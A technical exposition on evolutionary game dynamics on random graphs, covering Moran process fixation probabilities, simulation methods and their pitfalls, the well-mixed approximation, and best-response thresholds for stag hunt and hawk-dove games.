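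The number of equations doubles with each extra player. Hindersin and colleagues calculate that a full table of transition probabilities for 20 players would take about 8,800 gigabytes. Almost all the entries are zero, because a state can change in at most 20 ways. Storing only the nonzero entries takes about 168 megabytes. This let them solve random graphs of 23 players with p = 0.5 in a few minutes on a laptop. Stored the same way, the table would need about 260 gigabytes for 30 players and about 350 terabytes for 40. Whether a fundamentally faster exact method exists was still an open question, according to *Fixation Maximization in the Positional Moran Process* (2022).

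Symmetry can make the problem much smaller. On a complete graph, n − 1 unknowns are enough. On a cycle, the descendants of a single mutant always form one unbroken block, so only its length matters. On a star, only the hub's type and the number of mutant leaves matter, which gives 2n states. Mertzios and Spirakis (2012), in *Strong Bounds for Evolution in Networks*, note that most exact work had concerned small graphs or symmetric families such as these. A graph drawn from G(n,p) rarely has enough symmetry to help.

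For very small populations, researchers can solve every graph instead of sampling. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2018), in *Evolutionary regime transitions in structured populations*, used a database of all 11,989,763 connected graphs with two to ten vertices, with mutant fitness from 0.25 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Under birth-death updating, advantageous mutants were more likely to fix on most graphs than on the complete graph. On some graphs, however, the effect reversed as fitness increased, and on 19 ten-vertex graphs it reversed three times. A comparison at a single fitness, such as the one above for the line, may therefore not hold at other values.

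Two special cases avoid the exponential growth. Without selection, the chance that a given player is a mutant depends only on the same chances for its neighbours, so only n quantities need to be computed instead of 2^n. *A Novel Analytical Method for Evolutionary Graph Theory Problems* (2013) uses this to compute fixation probabilities to any chosen tolerance, much faster than by simulation. Under weak selection, the running time of the random-walk method grows only as a power of n for both constant fitness and games, as Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixation location in structured populations*.

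### What approximation algorithms guarantee

Beyond about 25 players, it is more practical to simulate the process many times and count how often the mutant wins. Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues (2011), in *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process*, proved that this works on every connected undirected graph under birth-death if the mutant has constant fitness r of at least 1. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, and its answer is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true value with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the algorithm and taking the median answer can make the chance of a larger error as small as desired.

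The proof requires fixation to be reasonably common and contests to be short. A mutant with r ≥ 1 at a random vertex wins with probability at least 1/n, so the number of runs needed grows only as n². To bound the length of a contest, Díaz and colleagues give each mutant a weight of 1 divided by its degree and track the total weight. Suppose a mutant u is next to a resident v. The mutant replaces the resident at a rate proportional to r/deg(u), which adds 1/deg(v) to the total. The resident replaces the mutant at a rate proportional to 1/deg(v), which subtracts 1/deg(u). The expected change in the total is therefore proportional to (r − 1)/(deg(u) · deg(v)), which is positive when r exceeds 1. Because the total drifts upwards but cannot exceed n, the expected length of a contest is at most n⁴ · r/(r − 1) steps.

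The original algorithm is too conservative to be practical. For 100 players, r = 1.1 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, it requires about 1.4 million runs of up to 12 quadrillion steps each. Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak (2017), in *Faster Monte-Carlo Algorithms for Fixation Probability of the Moran Process*, made it much faster by simulating only the steps in which a player changes type, which doesn't affect the chance of winning. They also proved that, for any whole number x, the chance that a contest is still undecided after 6xnΔ/min(r − 1, 1) such steps is at most 2^(−x), where Δ is the largest degree. With 100 players, Δ = 20 and r = 1.1, fewer than one run in a billion lasts beyond 3.6 million such steps.

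Goldberg, Lapinskas and Richerby (2018) showed in *Phase Transitions of the Moran Process and Algorithmic Consequences* that a run can stop early once the mutants are overwhelmingly likely to win. The running time then does not depend on n, provided that degrees have a fixed upper limit and the program already knows a few basic facts about the graph. For death-birth updating and mixtures of birth-death and death-birth updating, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* for nearly all graphs drawn from G(n,p) when the mean degree is well above log n and r exceeds 1.

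These guarantees do not cover disadvantageous mutants, because their chance of winning can shrink exponentially with n. A mutant with a 10 per cent disadvantage in a well-mixed population of 100 wins about three times in a million, so even a million runs would give only a rough estimate. Estimating the chance of extinction instead does not help, since a tiny relative error in 0.999997 can be larger than the 0.000003 chance of winning.

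The guarantees do not extend to games either. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that approximation is considerably harder for games on graphs, where some problems are PSPACE-complete and so thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. In a game such as hawk-dove, the upward drift can disappear and contests can become extremely long. We can still simulate the game, but we have to judge the accuracy of the answer from the runs themselves.

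### A simulation procedure

1. Draw a graph from G(n,p). Search outwards from any player to check that the graph is connected, and keep a count of the draws that fail.
2. Place the mutant at a vertex chosen uniformly at random, or use every vertex equally often.
3. Apply the update rule until all players are of one type. To skip idle steps under birth-death, choose the parent with probability proportional to its fitness times the share of its neighbours that are of the other type, then replace one of those neighbours at random. In a game, recalculate the payoffs of the changed player and its neighbours after each change.
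4. Record the outcome, the graph, the starting vertex and the number of steps. Flag any run that hits the time limit.
5. Repeat on many graphs, then compute the average and its standard error.

It helps to test the program on a case with a known answer before using it on large graphs. Dew and Overton compared 100,000 runs with exact formulas for complete graphs and stars of four players. On the three-player line, 100,000 birth-death runs should give a fixation probability of 0.583 with a standard error of 0.0016, small enough to distinguish it easily from 0.571.

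The standard error of a fixation probability φ estimated from R runs on a single graph is √(φ(1 − φ)/R). For an average over random graphs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the fixation probabilities computed on each graph, divided by the square root of the number of graphs. For a fixed total number of runs, one run on each of many graphs gives the most precise average, but several runs per graph are needed to see how much the graphs differ.

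Small fixation probabilities require many runs. Suppose we want to distinguish 0.010 from 0.012. With 1,000 runs of each, we would expect 10 and 12 successes, but each count has a standard deviation of more than 3. The number of runs needed in each condition is

R = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.010 · 0.990 + 0.012 · 0.988] / (0.012 − 0.010)²

which is about 43,000. Here 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference that does not exist, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. Leaving out the 0.84 gives about 21,000 runs, but the experiment would then miss the difference half the time. If one value is known exactly, such as the 1/n for a neutral mutant among 100 players, about 20,500 runs of the other condition are enough. A difference half as large needs roughly four times as many runs.

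### Errors and how they show

More runs on one graph make the estimate for that graph more precise but provide no information about other graphs. Under death-birth, 100,000 runs on a three-player graph would give about 0.407 if the graph drawn was a line and about 0.444 if it was a triangle, each with a standard error of about 0.0016. If the estimate changes by far more than its standard error when a new graph is drawn, the study needs more graphs.

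A time limit can make an unfinished contest look like coexistence. If we stop birth-death on the line after three steps, 51 per cent of runs still contain both types, although every run would eventually end. Dropping those runs makes the estimated fixation probability too low, because extinction can happen in one step and fixation takes at least two. Mutants win only 38 per cent of the finished runs, instead of 58 per cent when all runs are allowed to end. Extending the limit several times over tests for this error. If the share of mixed runs keeps falling, the limit was too short. If it barely changes, repeating the test at several population sizes shows how the duration grows with n.

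Discarding disconnected graphs is common, and *Motion, fixation probability and the choice of an evolutionary process* does it even for players scattered at random in space, but at small p it biases the sample towards dense graphs. At p = 0.2, only about 14 per cent of draws are connected with eight players, and about 10 per cent with three. The connected three-player graphs have a mean degree of 1.4, although 2p is only 0.4. On three-player graphs, a mutant of fitness 2 under birth-death has an average fixation probability of 0.582 across the connected draws, but 0.061 if we count the disconnected ones as zero. Plotting only the first number would make p seem almost irrelevant. Reporting the share of draws kept and comparing their mean degree with (n − 1)p reveals the bias.

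An uneven choice of starting vertex is harder to notice. A programmer might pick a random edge and put the mutant at one end of it, which favours vertices with many neighbours. On the line, the mutant then starts in the middle half the time. The birth-death result falls from 0.583 to 0.542, so the line appears to have a lower fixation probability than the complete graph (0.571) when it actually has a higher one. The death-birth result rises from 0.407 to 0.444, exactly the complete graph's value, so the real difference between the two graphs disappears.

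Running the program with r = 1 shows the mistake. Díaz and colleagues imagine giving every player its own colour. With no selection, one colour must eventually take over, so the players' chances add up to 1 and a uniformly placed mutant wins with probability 1/n on any connected graph. On the line, the random-edge method gives 0.300 and 0.375 instead of 0.333. Brewster, Huang and colleagues cite earlier results that a neutral mutant's chance from a given vertex is proportional to 1/degree under birth-death and to the degree under death-birth.

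If mutants arise as copying errors during birth-death, an uneven start is the right model, because mutants appear where offspring land. On the line, that is the middle vertex two thirds of the time. *Environmental Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2013) uses these weights for its own three-vertex graph. In our example, these weights give a fixation probability of 0.500, so the line hinders the mutant, whereas it helped when every starting vertex was equally likely.

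## When a random graph behaves like a well-mixed population

Exact solution is feasible only up to about 25 players, and each simulation covers only one set of payoffs. On some graphs we need neither, because a mutant has the same chance of taking over as in a well-mixed population, and the Moran formula gives that chance. The simplest case is constant fitness (r for a mutant, 1 for a resident), because the edges then affect only who can replace whom.

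### Equal degrees

Under birth-death, a player u sends its offspring to a given neighbour with probability 1/deg(u). The temperature of a player v is the sum of these probabilities over all of v's neighbours, and it measures how often offspring land on v when everyone is equally fit. By the isothermal theorem (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005), a randomly placed mutant has exactly the Moran fixation probability if all temperatures are equal.

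On a connected undirected graph, all players have the same temperature only if they all have the same degree. The average temperature is always 1, so equal temperatures must all be 1. If the smallest degree is k, a player with k neighbours has temperature at most k · 1/k = 1, because each neighbour has degree at least k. Its temperature is 1 only if every neighbour has degree exactly k. The same argument then applies to those neighbours, and so on through the whole graph.

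The theorem holds because the number of mutants can change only across an edge between a mutant and a resident. If everyone has k neighbours, the mutant sends offspring across that edge at a rate proportional to r/k and the resident at a rate proportional to 1/k. A gain is therefore r times as likely as a loss, wherever the mutants are, and for a given population size the Moran formula depends only on that ratio. A mutant with r = 1.1 has a 9.1 per cent chance of taking over on a ring of 100 players and the same chance on a complete graph, although the contest takes far longer on the ring.

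There is no such theorem for death-birth updating. On the ring of 100, the formula in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* gives this mutant a fixation probability of 8.7 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent on the complete graph. When a neighbour of a lone mutant dies, the mutant competes with k − 1 residents for the empty site and wins with probability r/(r + k − 1), which is less than r/k. The odds that the mutant gains a player before it dies are kr/(r + k − 1), or 1.048 on the ring instead of 1.1. With 100 neighbours the odds are 1.099, so the shortfall shrinks as the degree grows.

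### Nearly equal degrees

The isothermal theorem covers only graphs that meet its condition exactly, and a graph drawn from G(n,p) almost never has equal degrees. Adlam and Nowak (2014), in *Universality of Fixation Probabilities in Randomly Structured Populations*, extended the result to such graphs in two steps.

For any set S of players, let out(S) be the sum, over all edges leading out of S, of the probability that the parent chooses that edge, and let in(S) be the same sum for edges leading in. When the mutants occupy S, a gain is r · out(S)/in(S) times as likely as a loss. In their robustness step, Adlam and Nowak prove that if out(S)/in(S) is within ε of 1 for every S, the fixation probability is within ε of the Moran formula for every r. Under that condition, the odds of a gain against a loss always lie between r(1 − ε) and r(1 + ε). A random walk with constant odds r(1 − ε) can be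 linked to the contest so that the walk never gets ahead of the number of mutants. If the walk reaches n, the mutants have won, so the Moran formula at r(1 − ε) is a lower bound on the fixation probability. A similar walk gives the upper bound.

A graph can fail to behave like a well-mixed population even if every player has a temperature close to 1. Adlam and Nowak give an example with four players in two pairs, where each player nearly always replaces its partner. Members of the first pair send an offspring to the second pair with probability ε, but members of the second pair send one back with probability ε². All four temperatures are close to 1, yet with ε = 0.01, mutants who hold the first pair send out 100 times as many offspring as they take in.

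The large-deviation step shows that random graphs meet the stronger condition. The theorem covers directed graphs in which each ordered pair of players has an independent random weight. The weight is positive with a constant probability p, and very large weights must be rare. A player's temperature is then a sum of about n small contributions, and it differs from 1 by roughly 1/√n. Large-deviation bounds, which limit how often such a sum lands far from its mean, show that with high probability all n temperatures are about this close to 1 at once. The difference between out(S) and in(S) is the sum of these deviations over the members of S, so it is at most about |S|/√n. For any S up to half the population, in(S) is at least a constant times |S|. Dividing the difference by in(S) therefore gives an error of about 1/√n, times a power of log n, for all r at once.

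The simulations used ten random graphs for each setting, with 10,000 runs per graph at fitness values up to 10. At p = 1 the results matched the formula up to sampling noise. At p = 0.6 and p = 0.3 they approached it as n grew, more slowly at p = 0.3. Small graphs tended to favour the weaker type, partly because Adlam and Nowak kept degenerate graphs in the sample. If a directed graph has one player whom nobody can replace, a mutant can win only by starting in that player's position, which happens with probability 1/n whatever the mutant's fitness.

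### How sparse the graph can be

Adlam and Nowak conjectured that many other random graphs behave this way, though they acknowledged that exceptions are easy to construct. They also asked whether p could shrink as n grows. In *The Moran process on a random graph*, Frieze and Pegden (2024) answered that question for the undirected G(n,p) down to the connectivity threshold. If d exceeds log n by an amount that grows without limit, an advantageous mutant at a random vertex takes over with probability tending to 1 − 1/r, under both birth-death and death-birth updating. For a mutant with r ≤ 1, the probability tends to 0 wherever it starts.

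Near the threshold, however, the mutant's starting vertex matters. About log n players have only one neighbour, and many more have far fewer than average. Frieze and Pegden prove that the mutant's chance depends in the limit only on its own degree or, if one of its neighbours has unusually few neighbours, on that neighbour's degree. They give most of the values only as recurrences, but a short calculation solves the main case.

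Suppose the mutant starts with αd neighbours, all of them ordinary. Under birth-death it reproduces at rate r and its neighbours replace it at rate α. Its descendants mostly land on ordinary vertices, where the rates are r and 1, so each descendant's line dies out with probability 1/r. Let q be the probability that the first mutant's line dies out. Either a neighbour's offspring replaces the mutant first, or the mutant reproduces first and then both lines must die out:

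q = [α + r · q · (1/r)] / (α + r)

Solving for q gives a fixation probability of

1 − q = (r − 1) / (r − 1 + α)

Under death-birth, the mutant fills neighbouring vacancies at rate rα and dies at rate 1, which has the same effect as replacing α by 1/α in the birth-death case. With r = 1.1, a mutant with half the average number of neighbours wins 16.7 per cent of the time under birth-death and 4.8 per cent under death-birth. For a mutant with twice the average number, the two percentages are reversed.

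These results are limits as the number of players, n, grows, and the proof's estimates converge to them extremely slowly. Frieze and Pegden count a degree as ordinary if it is within a fraction 1/log log log n of the average. That fraction is still above 1 for a million players and falls to one half only when n is about 10^703. For populations of realistic size, the theorem indicates what to expect but does not bound the error.

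### Small random graphs amplify or suppress selection

For small populations, the error from treating the graph as well mixed has a consistent direction that depends on the update rule. An amplifier of selection is a graph that raises the fixation probability of advantageous mutants and lowers that of disadvantageous ones, compared with the complete graph, and a suppressor does the opposite.

*Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, by Hindersin and Traulsen, tests graphs of up to 14 vertices drawn from G(n,p) over the whole range of p. It calculates the exact fixation probability of a mutant starting at a random vertex of each connected graph, for fitness values of 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. A graph counts as an amplifier only if the mutant's fixation probability is higher than on the complete graph at all three values above 1 and lower at 0.75.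 A suppressor must show the reverse at all four values. Each graph is compared with the complete graph under the same update rule, which matters in small populations. With four players and r = 2, the fixation probability on the complete graph is 53.3 per cent under birth-death and 42.9 per cent under death-birth, so using the birth-death baseline for both rules would make the complete graph look like a suppressor under death-birth.

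Almost every graph with unequal degrees was an amplifier under birth-death, while almost every graph was a suppressor under death-birth, where the survey found no amplifiers. The ring of four players fitted neither class under death-birth, because it lowers the chances of both good and bad mutants. Many directed graphs suppressed selection even under birth-death, which is consistent with what Adlam and Nowak saw in their small directed graphs. The effects were mostly small. Testing four fitness values can miss a reversal between or beyond them, and Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues later found such reversals.

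The degrees explain both patterns. Under birth-death, we weight each player by 1/degree, as in Díaz and colleagues' proof. Across an edge between a mutant with a neighbours and a resident with b, the expected change in the mutants' total weight is proportional to (r − 1)/(ab). For r close to 1, the variance of that change is proportional to (1/a + 1/b)/(ab). The strength of selection relative to chance is therefore proportional to (r − 1)/(1/a + 1/b). To compare graphs, we multiply this ratio by the total weight of all players. If everyone has k neighbours, the product is n(r − 1)/2. On a large star, each edge joins a player of degree 1 to one of degree n − 1, and the product is about n(r − 1), twice as large.

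The star thus has the same effect as doubling the mutant's advantage. With 100 players and r = 1.1, the fixation probability is 17.0 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent on the complete graph. In a small irregular graph, well-connected players must have poorly connected neighbours, so most such graphs show a little of the star's effect. In a large G(n,p), the degrees at the two ends of an edge are nearly independent, so the product, averaged over edges, is again about n(r − 1)/2.

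Under death-birth, each player is weighted by its degree. When a player with k neighbours changes type, the weighted total changes by k, so that player adds to the random variation in proportion to k² but to selection only in proportion to k. Well-connected players therefore increase the role of chance. In a large random graph, a slightly advantageous mutant's advantage is multiplied by about (mean degree)²/(mean squared degree). For Poisson degrees this factor is d/(d + 1), a loss of 9 per cent at d = 10 and 1 per cent at d = 100. On the star of 100 players, the mutant with r = 1.1 wins only 1.1 per cent of the time, barely more often than a neutral one.

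A few graphs don't have this conflict. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* identifies a class of graphs that amplify selection under both rules for r between 1 and 1.2.

### Mixing the two rules

Brewster and colleagues, in their 2026 work on mixed updating, show that a mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating need not fall between the two rules, even though they have opposite effects. Let δ be the probability that a step is death-birth. A neutral mutant at a random vertex has a 1/n chance of taking over the population for every δ. At δ = 1/2, the chance is exactly 1/n from each vertex of any graph, because the biases that the two rules create across an edge cancel.

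Because of that cancellation, a mutant's chance of winning under a mixture of the two rules can fall outside the range set by the pure rules. In a five-player graph from Brewster and colleagues' 2025 paper, a neutral mutant at one vertex with two neighbours wins with probability 0.194 under birth-death, 0.167 under death-birth and 0.200 under an even mix. Computing only the two pure rules can miss the largest value. If everyone has about the same number of neighbours, δ makes little difference to the mutant's chance of winning.

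On graphs with very unequal degrees, even a low natural death rate can reverse the result. Dew and Overton show that a large star suppresses selection once the natural death rate exceeds about 1/√n. For n = 10,000 players the threshold is 0.01, or about one death-birth step in a hundred if the average birth rate is 1. More generally, Brewster and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that any fixed share of death-birth steps confines amplification to a limited range of advantages.

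The mix of birth-death and death-birth updates also matters in games. Zukewich and colleagues showed that, on a graph where everyone has k neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation in the donation game when b/c > k/δ, where δ is the fraction of updates that are death-birth. An even mix therefore requires twice the benefit-to-cost ratio that pure death-birth does, and pure birth-death never favours cooperation.

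### Which strategies resist invasion in a game

In a game, the well-mixed equations hold only if the mix of strategies around each player resembles the mix in the whole population. Equal degrees are not enough, because two players with the same number of neighbours can earn very different payoffs.

Kearns and Suri (2006), in *Networks Preserving Evolutionary Equilibria and the Power of Randomization*, ask whether a strategy that is evolutionarily stable in a well-mixed population stays stable on a graph. Each player's payoff is averaged over its neighbours, and a fixed share of the players, below some threshold, adopt a mutant strategy. The mutant set "contracts" if all but a vanishing fraction of the mutants have at least one non-mutant neighbour with a higher payoff. A strategy is stable on the graph if every such mutant set contracts once n is large enough.

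Their theorem covers every symmetric two-player game. If p is at least a constant times 1/n^c for some c below 1, a strategy that is stable in the well-mixed population is, with high probability, also stable on G(n,p). This holds even if an adversary sees the graph before choosing the mutants. The mean degree must therefore grow like a power of n, faster than the log n that connectivity requires.

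The proof first shows that, whichever players the adversary picks, all but about (log n)/p of the others have close to the overall share of mutants among their neighbours. Their payoffs are therefore close to the well-mixed values. It then shows that nearly every player has a non-mutant neighbour with such a payoff. Since the original strategy earns more than the mutant one at these payoffs, nearly every mutant has a neighbour who earns more.

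In the stag hunt, both strategies pass the test. A population of hare hunters resists any set of stag hunters that makes up less than a third of the players, and a population of stag hunters resists any set of hare hunters that makes up less than two thirds. In the hawk-dove game, neither pure strategy is stable even in the well-mixed population, because a rare hawk or dove does better than the majority.

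Contraction is defined by comparing payoffs, and Kearns and Suri specify no update rule. A mutant with one better-paid neighbour might still keep its strategy, for instance if its other neighbours are mutants who earn more. The definition also ignores groups that make up a vanishing share of the population, so the theorem does not rule out a small pocket of surviving mutants. Kearns and Suri show that comparable results fail if the definition requires every mutant to have a better-paid neighbour. The constants are also so large that, for a million players, their bound on the number of unrepresentative players falls below the whole population only when d exceeds about 12,000.

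Kearns and Suri prove that the same stability holds for randomly placed mutants on any graph in which every vertex has degree at least a fixed positive power of n. A stable strategy is therefore at risk only when an unfavorable graph is combined with an unfavorable placement of mutants.

### A test for the well-mixed approximation

The first check is whether the graph is connected, which requires d to be comfortably above log n. After that, the mean degree needed depends on the quantity we want. The table gives approximate figures for a million players. The third column applies the formula for a given starting degree to the least and most connected players, and is rough at d = 20. The last column assumes that 40 per cent of players, chosen at random, hunt stag, which would make stag the better choice for everyone in a well-mixed population.

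| Mean degree d | Lowest and highest degree | Fixation chance by starting vertex (birth-death, r = 1.1) | Loss of a small advantage (death-birth, random start) | Players with d neighbours for whom hare pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 and 45 | 4 to 40% | 5% | 25% |
| 100 | 56 and 151 | 6 to 15% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 853 and 1,154 | 8 to 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If an advantageous mutant starts at a random vertex, a hundred neighbours per vertex are more than enough for the graph to behave like a well-mixed population. If the mutant starts at a particular vertex, we should use the formula with α unless that vertex's degree is close to d.

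For a particular undirected graph under birth-death, the ratio D of the largest degree to the smallest gives strict bounds on the fixation probability. Each edge between a mutant and a resident favours the mutant by a factor between r/D and rD, so the fixation probability lies between the Moran values for those two fitnesses. These bounds are wide. Even at d = 1,000, D is about 1.35, and for r = 1.1 the bounds run from almost 0 to 33 per cent. The well-mixed approximation is usually much more accurate than they guarantee.

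Whether a random graph behaves like a well-mixed population depends partly on how far the starting share x of a strategy is from the threshold x* at which the two strategies earn the same. The share that a player sees among d randomly chosen neighbours typically differs from x by √(x(1 − x)/d). If the gap between x and x* is at least four times this, almost every player sees a share on the same side of x* as x. For the stag hunt at x = 0.4, this requires about 860 neighbours. Copying then makes neighbours more alike than they would be by chance, by an amount of order 1/d, so the graph behaves like a well-mixed population only if the difference in payoff between the strategies is also large compared with 1/d of the payoffs at stake. On dense graphs, this similarity is too weak to sustain cooperation in the donation game.

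The theorems bound the absolute error, so very small probabilities need separate treatment. An error of 0.001 is harmless when the fixation probability is 0.09, but it can be larger than the fixation probability of a disadvantageous mutant. Even when the approximation predicts the winner correctly, it can be badly wrong about how long the contest lasts, as it is for the ring under birth-death updating.

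## Best response when the game favours one equilibrium

A player's best response depends only on whether the share of its neighbours playing a given strategy is above or below a threshold. If the game favours one equilibrium, a half-and-half start puts most players well to one side of that threshold, so small differences between neighbourhoods rarely matter. Chellig and colleagues analyse this case on a graph drawn once from G(n,p). Each player starts with either strategy with probability one half, all players update simultaneously, and a player switches only if the other strategy would earn more.

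### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose a player has a neighbours who play A and b neighbours who play B. Strategy A would earn a · u(A,A) + b · u(A,B), and strategy B would earn a · u(B,A) + b · u(B,B). A therefore earns more when

a · [u(A,A) − u(B,A)] > b · [u(B,B) − u(A,B)]

The payoff skew is the ratio of the two brackets:

λ = [u(B,B) − u(A,B)] / [u(A,A) − u(B,A)]

In a coordination game both brackets are positive, so A earns more when a > λb. In an anti-coordination game both are negative, which reverses the inequality to a < λb. In both games, the threshold share of neighbours playing A is λ/(1 + λ), which is also the mixed equilibrium x* of the replicator equation.

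For the stag hunt, λ = (1 − 0)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, so a player hunts stag when more than a third of its neighbours do. For the hawk-dove game, λ = (2 − 4)/(−1 − 0) = 2, so a player chooses hawk when it has fewer than two hawk neighbours for every dove neighbour. At λ = 1, players follow or oppose the majority of their neighbours. Other values bias that rule towards one strategy. Exchanging the names A and B turns λ into 1/λ, so we measure the strength of the bias by the larger of the two, Λ, which equals 2 in both games.

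In a coordination game, λ favours the risk-dominant strategy. In Miękisz's stag hunt, that strategy is hare and λ = 3/2, so under best response a population that starts evenly split moves to hare, although everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag.

### The first round

If half the players start with each strategy, about half of a typical player's neighbours hunt stag. This is above the one-third threshold, so the player chooses stag. It chooses hare only if it happens to have about twice as many hare-hunting neighbours as stag-hunting ones. In the hawk-dove game, about half of the neighbours are hawks, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so nearly everyone becomes a hawk.

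To show that this can happen to all players at once, Chellig and colleagues call a player balanced if its numbers of neighbours with each strategy are both within a fraction δ of the expected d/2. If δ is below 1/3, a balanced stag hunt player has fewer than two hare-hunting neighbours for each stag-hunting one, so it chooses stag. By a large-deviation bound, a given player is unbalanced with probability at most 2e^(−δ²d/7), so the expected number of unbalanced players is at most 2n · e^(−δ²d/7). This tends to zero if d exceeds a large enough constant times log n, and the probability that all players choose the same strategy after one round then tends to one.

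With δ just below 1/3, the bound requires d to be about 63 log n, or 870 for a million players. This is more than necessary. If we treat the numbers of stag-hunting and hare-hunting neighbours as independent Poisson variables with mean d/2, the chance that a player chooses hare shrinks roughly like e^(−0.055d), so about 18 log n neighbours are enough, or 250 for a million players. At d = 100, we would expect about 500 players in a million to hunt hare after the first round, and at d = 200 only one or two.

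The constant depends strongly on the bias. For general Λ, δ must be below (Λ − 1)/(Λ + 1). At Λ = 1.1 this limit is 0.048, and the bound requires about 3,100 log n neighbours. The argument fails at Λ = 1, where the limit is 0.

On sparser graphs, the first round leaves a minority. At d = 10, about 16 per cent of players hunt hare after one round, and about 0.2 per cent after two. Chellig and colleagues follow the players who have at least C neighbours, where C is a fixed number. When the minority is small, such a player can choose its strategy only if many of the player's neighbours belong to the minority, and a sparse random graph has too few edges around any small set for this to happen to many players. If C is large enough, the minority among these players shrinks to at most a tenth of its size each round, so it disappears within a number of rounds proportional to log n.

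So if d grows without limit, however slowly, nearly all players agree after that many rounds. Any exceptions in the largest component have few neighbours.

### Blocking stars

The structures that resist the favoured strategy are small. In an (ℓ,k)-blocking star, the centre's neighbours are ℓ leaves and k connectors. A leaf's only neighbour is the centre. Connectors link the star to the rest of the graph and may have any number of neighbours. Here k is the number of connectors, not a player's degree.

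In the stag hunt, a centre with two leaves and one connector can keep hunting hare, along with its leaves, while everyone else hunts stag. Each leaf plays only against the centre, so it earns 1 from hare and would earn nothing from stag. The centre earns 4 from hare, with 2 coming from the connector and 1 from each leaf. It would also earn 4 from stag, all from the connector. Neither the centre nor the leaves would gain by switching, so they keep their strategy.

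In the hawk-dove game, one leaf and two connectors are enough. The leaf plays dove, the centre plays hawk, and the connectors alternate with the rest of the population.

| Centre's situation | Its neighbours | Payoff from current strategy | Payoff from the other strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, centre hunts hare | 2 hare, 1 stag | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Hawk-dove, centre is a hawk, connectors are hawks | 2 hawks, 1 dove | −1 − 1 + 4 = 2 | 2 |
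| Hawk-dove, centre is a hawk, connectors are doves | 3 doves | 12 | 6 |

The centre never gains by switching. The leaf faces a hawk in every round, so it earns 0 as a dove and would earn −1 as a hawk. With a third connector, when the connectors were hawks, the centre would earn 1 as a hawk and 2 as a dove, so it would switch to dove and eventually alternate with them.

Other payoffs require different stars. In a coordination game with one connector, the leaves can resist if ℓ ≥ Λ, so the smallest such star has ℓ = ⌈Λ⌉. In an anti-coordination game, one leaf can keep the centre from switching strategy when there are at most ⌊Λ⌋ connectors.

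A blocking star also needs the right starting strategies. In the stag hunt, the centre must start on hare and at most one of its three neighbours can start on stag, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The centre then keeps hunting hare, and both leaves hunt hare from the next round on, because a leaf always copies what the centre did in the previous round. This includes every start with the centre and both leaves on hare, which has probability 1/8. From any other start, the star ends up hunting stag with everyone else.

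### How many stars to expect

To find the expected number of (ℓ,k)-blocking stars, we count the possible positions and multiply by the chance that a star occupies a given one:

- There are n choices of centre and about n^(ℓ+k)/(ℓ! k!) choices of leaves and connectors.
- All ℓ + k edges of the star are present with probability (d/n)^(ℓ+k).
- The centre and the ℓ leaves must have no other neighbours, which has probability about e^(−d) for each of them, or e^(−d(ℓ+1)) in all.

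The powers of n cancel except for one, which gives

expected number = n · d^(ℓ+k) · e^(−d(ℓ+1)) / (ℓ! k!)

Almost all of these stars belong to the largest component. The formula is n · d³ · e^(−3d)/2 with two leaves and one connector, and n · d³ · e^(−2d)/2 with one leaf and two connectors. The table gives both for a million players, with the number of isolated players for comparison.

| Mean degree d | Stag hunt stars (2 leaves, 1 connector) | Hawk-dove stars (1 leaf, 2 connectors) | Isolated players |
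|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 2,800 | 6,700 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 660 | 2,500 |
| 7.23 | 0.07 | 99 | 720 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 45 |
| 10.85 | 0.000005 | 0.24 | 19 |
| 13.8 | practically 0 | 0.001 | 1 |

Stag hunt stars disappear first because each requires three players with no neighbours outside the star. A hawk-dove star requires only two such players, and an isolated player is just one player with no neighbours.

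Very few players in the largest component keep hunting hare. At d = 5, about a quarter of the 19 stars do, which is about 15 players in a million. Larger structures can also do so, such as four players in a row whose two middle members each have one outside neighbour, but we expect only about three of those. By contrast, about 3,400 isolated players hunt hare because they started that way.

### The two thresholds

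The largest component becomes unanimous when the last suitable blocking star disappears. Chellig and colleagues locate this point by asking when the expected number of stars stops growing with n. In a coordination game, let ℓ be Λ rounded up. The threshold is

d = log n / (ℓ + 1) + log log n

If d exceeds this by an amount that grows without limit, the largest component reaches unanimity with high probability. If d falls short by such an amount, the probability of unanimity tends to zero. In an anti-coordination game, let k be Λ rounded down. The same statement holds with the threshold

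d = (1/2) · log n + [(1 + k)/2] · log log n

For a million players, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.63. The stag hunt has ℓ = 2 and a threshold of 4.6 + 2.6 = 7.2. The hawk-dove game has k = 2 and a threshold of 6.9 + 3.9 = 10.8. Both thresholds are below the connectivity threshold of 13.8, so everyone in the largest component can play the same strategy while isolated players still play the other.

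Above these thresholds, no other structure can persist, because poorly connected players are rarely neighbours. With high probability, they form clusters of at most three players in the stag hunt and at most two in the hawk-dove game. In a stag hunt cluster of two, a player next to the stag-hunting majority has at least one stag-hunting neighbour and at most one hare-hunting neighbour, so it switches to stag, and its partner then does the same. A row of three can persist only if neither end player has an outside neighbour, in which case it is a blocking star.

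The threshold formulas are only rough guides for a population of a given size. With a million players, the expected number of stars falls to one at d = 6.2 in the stag hunt and d = 10.0 in the hawk-dove game. The formulas give higher values because they replace log d with log log n, and the difference between these terms is negligible relative to log n only in extremely large populations.

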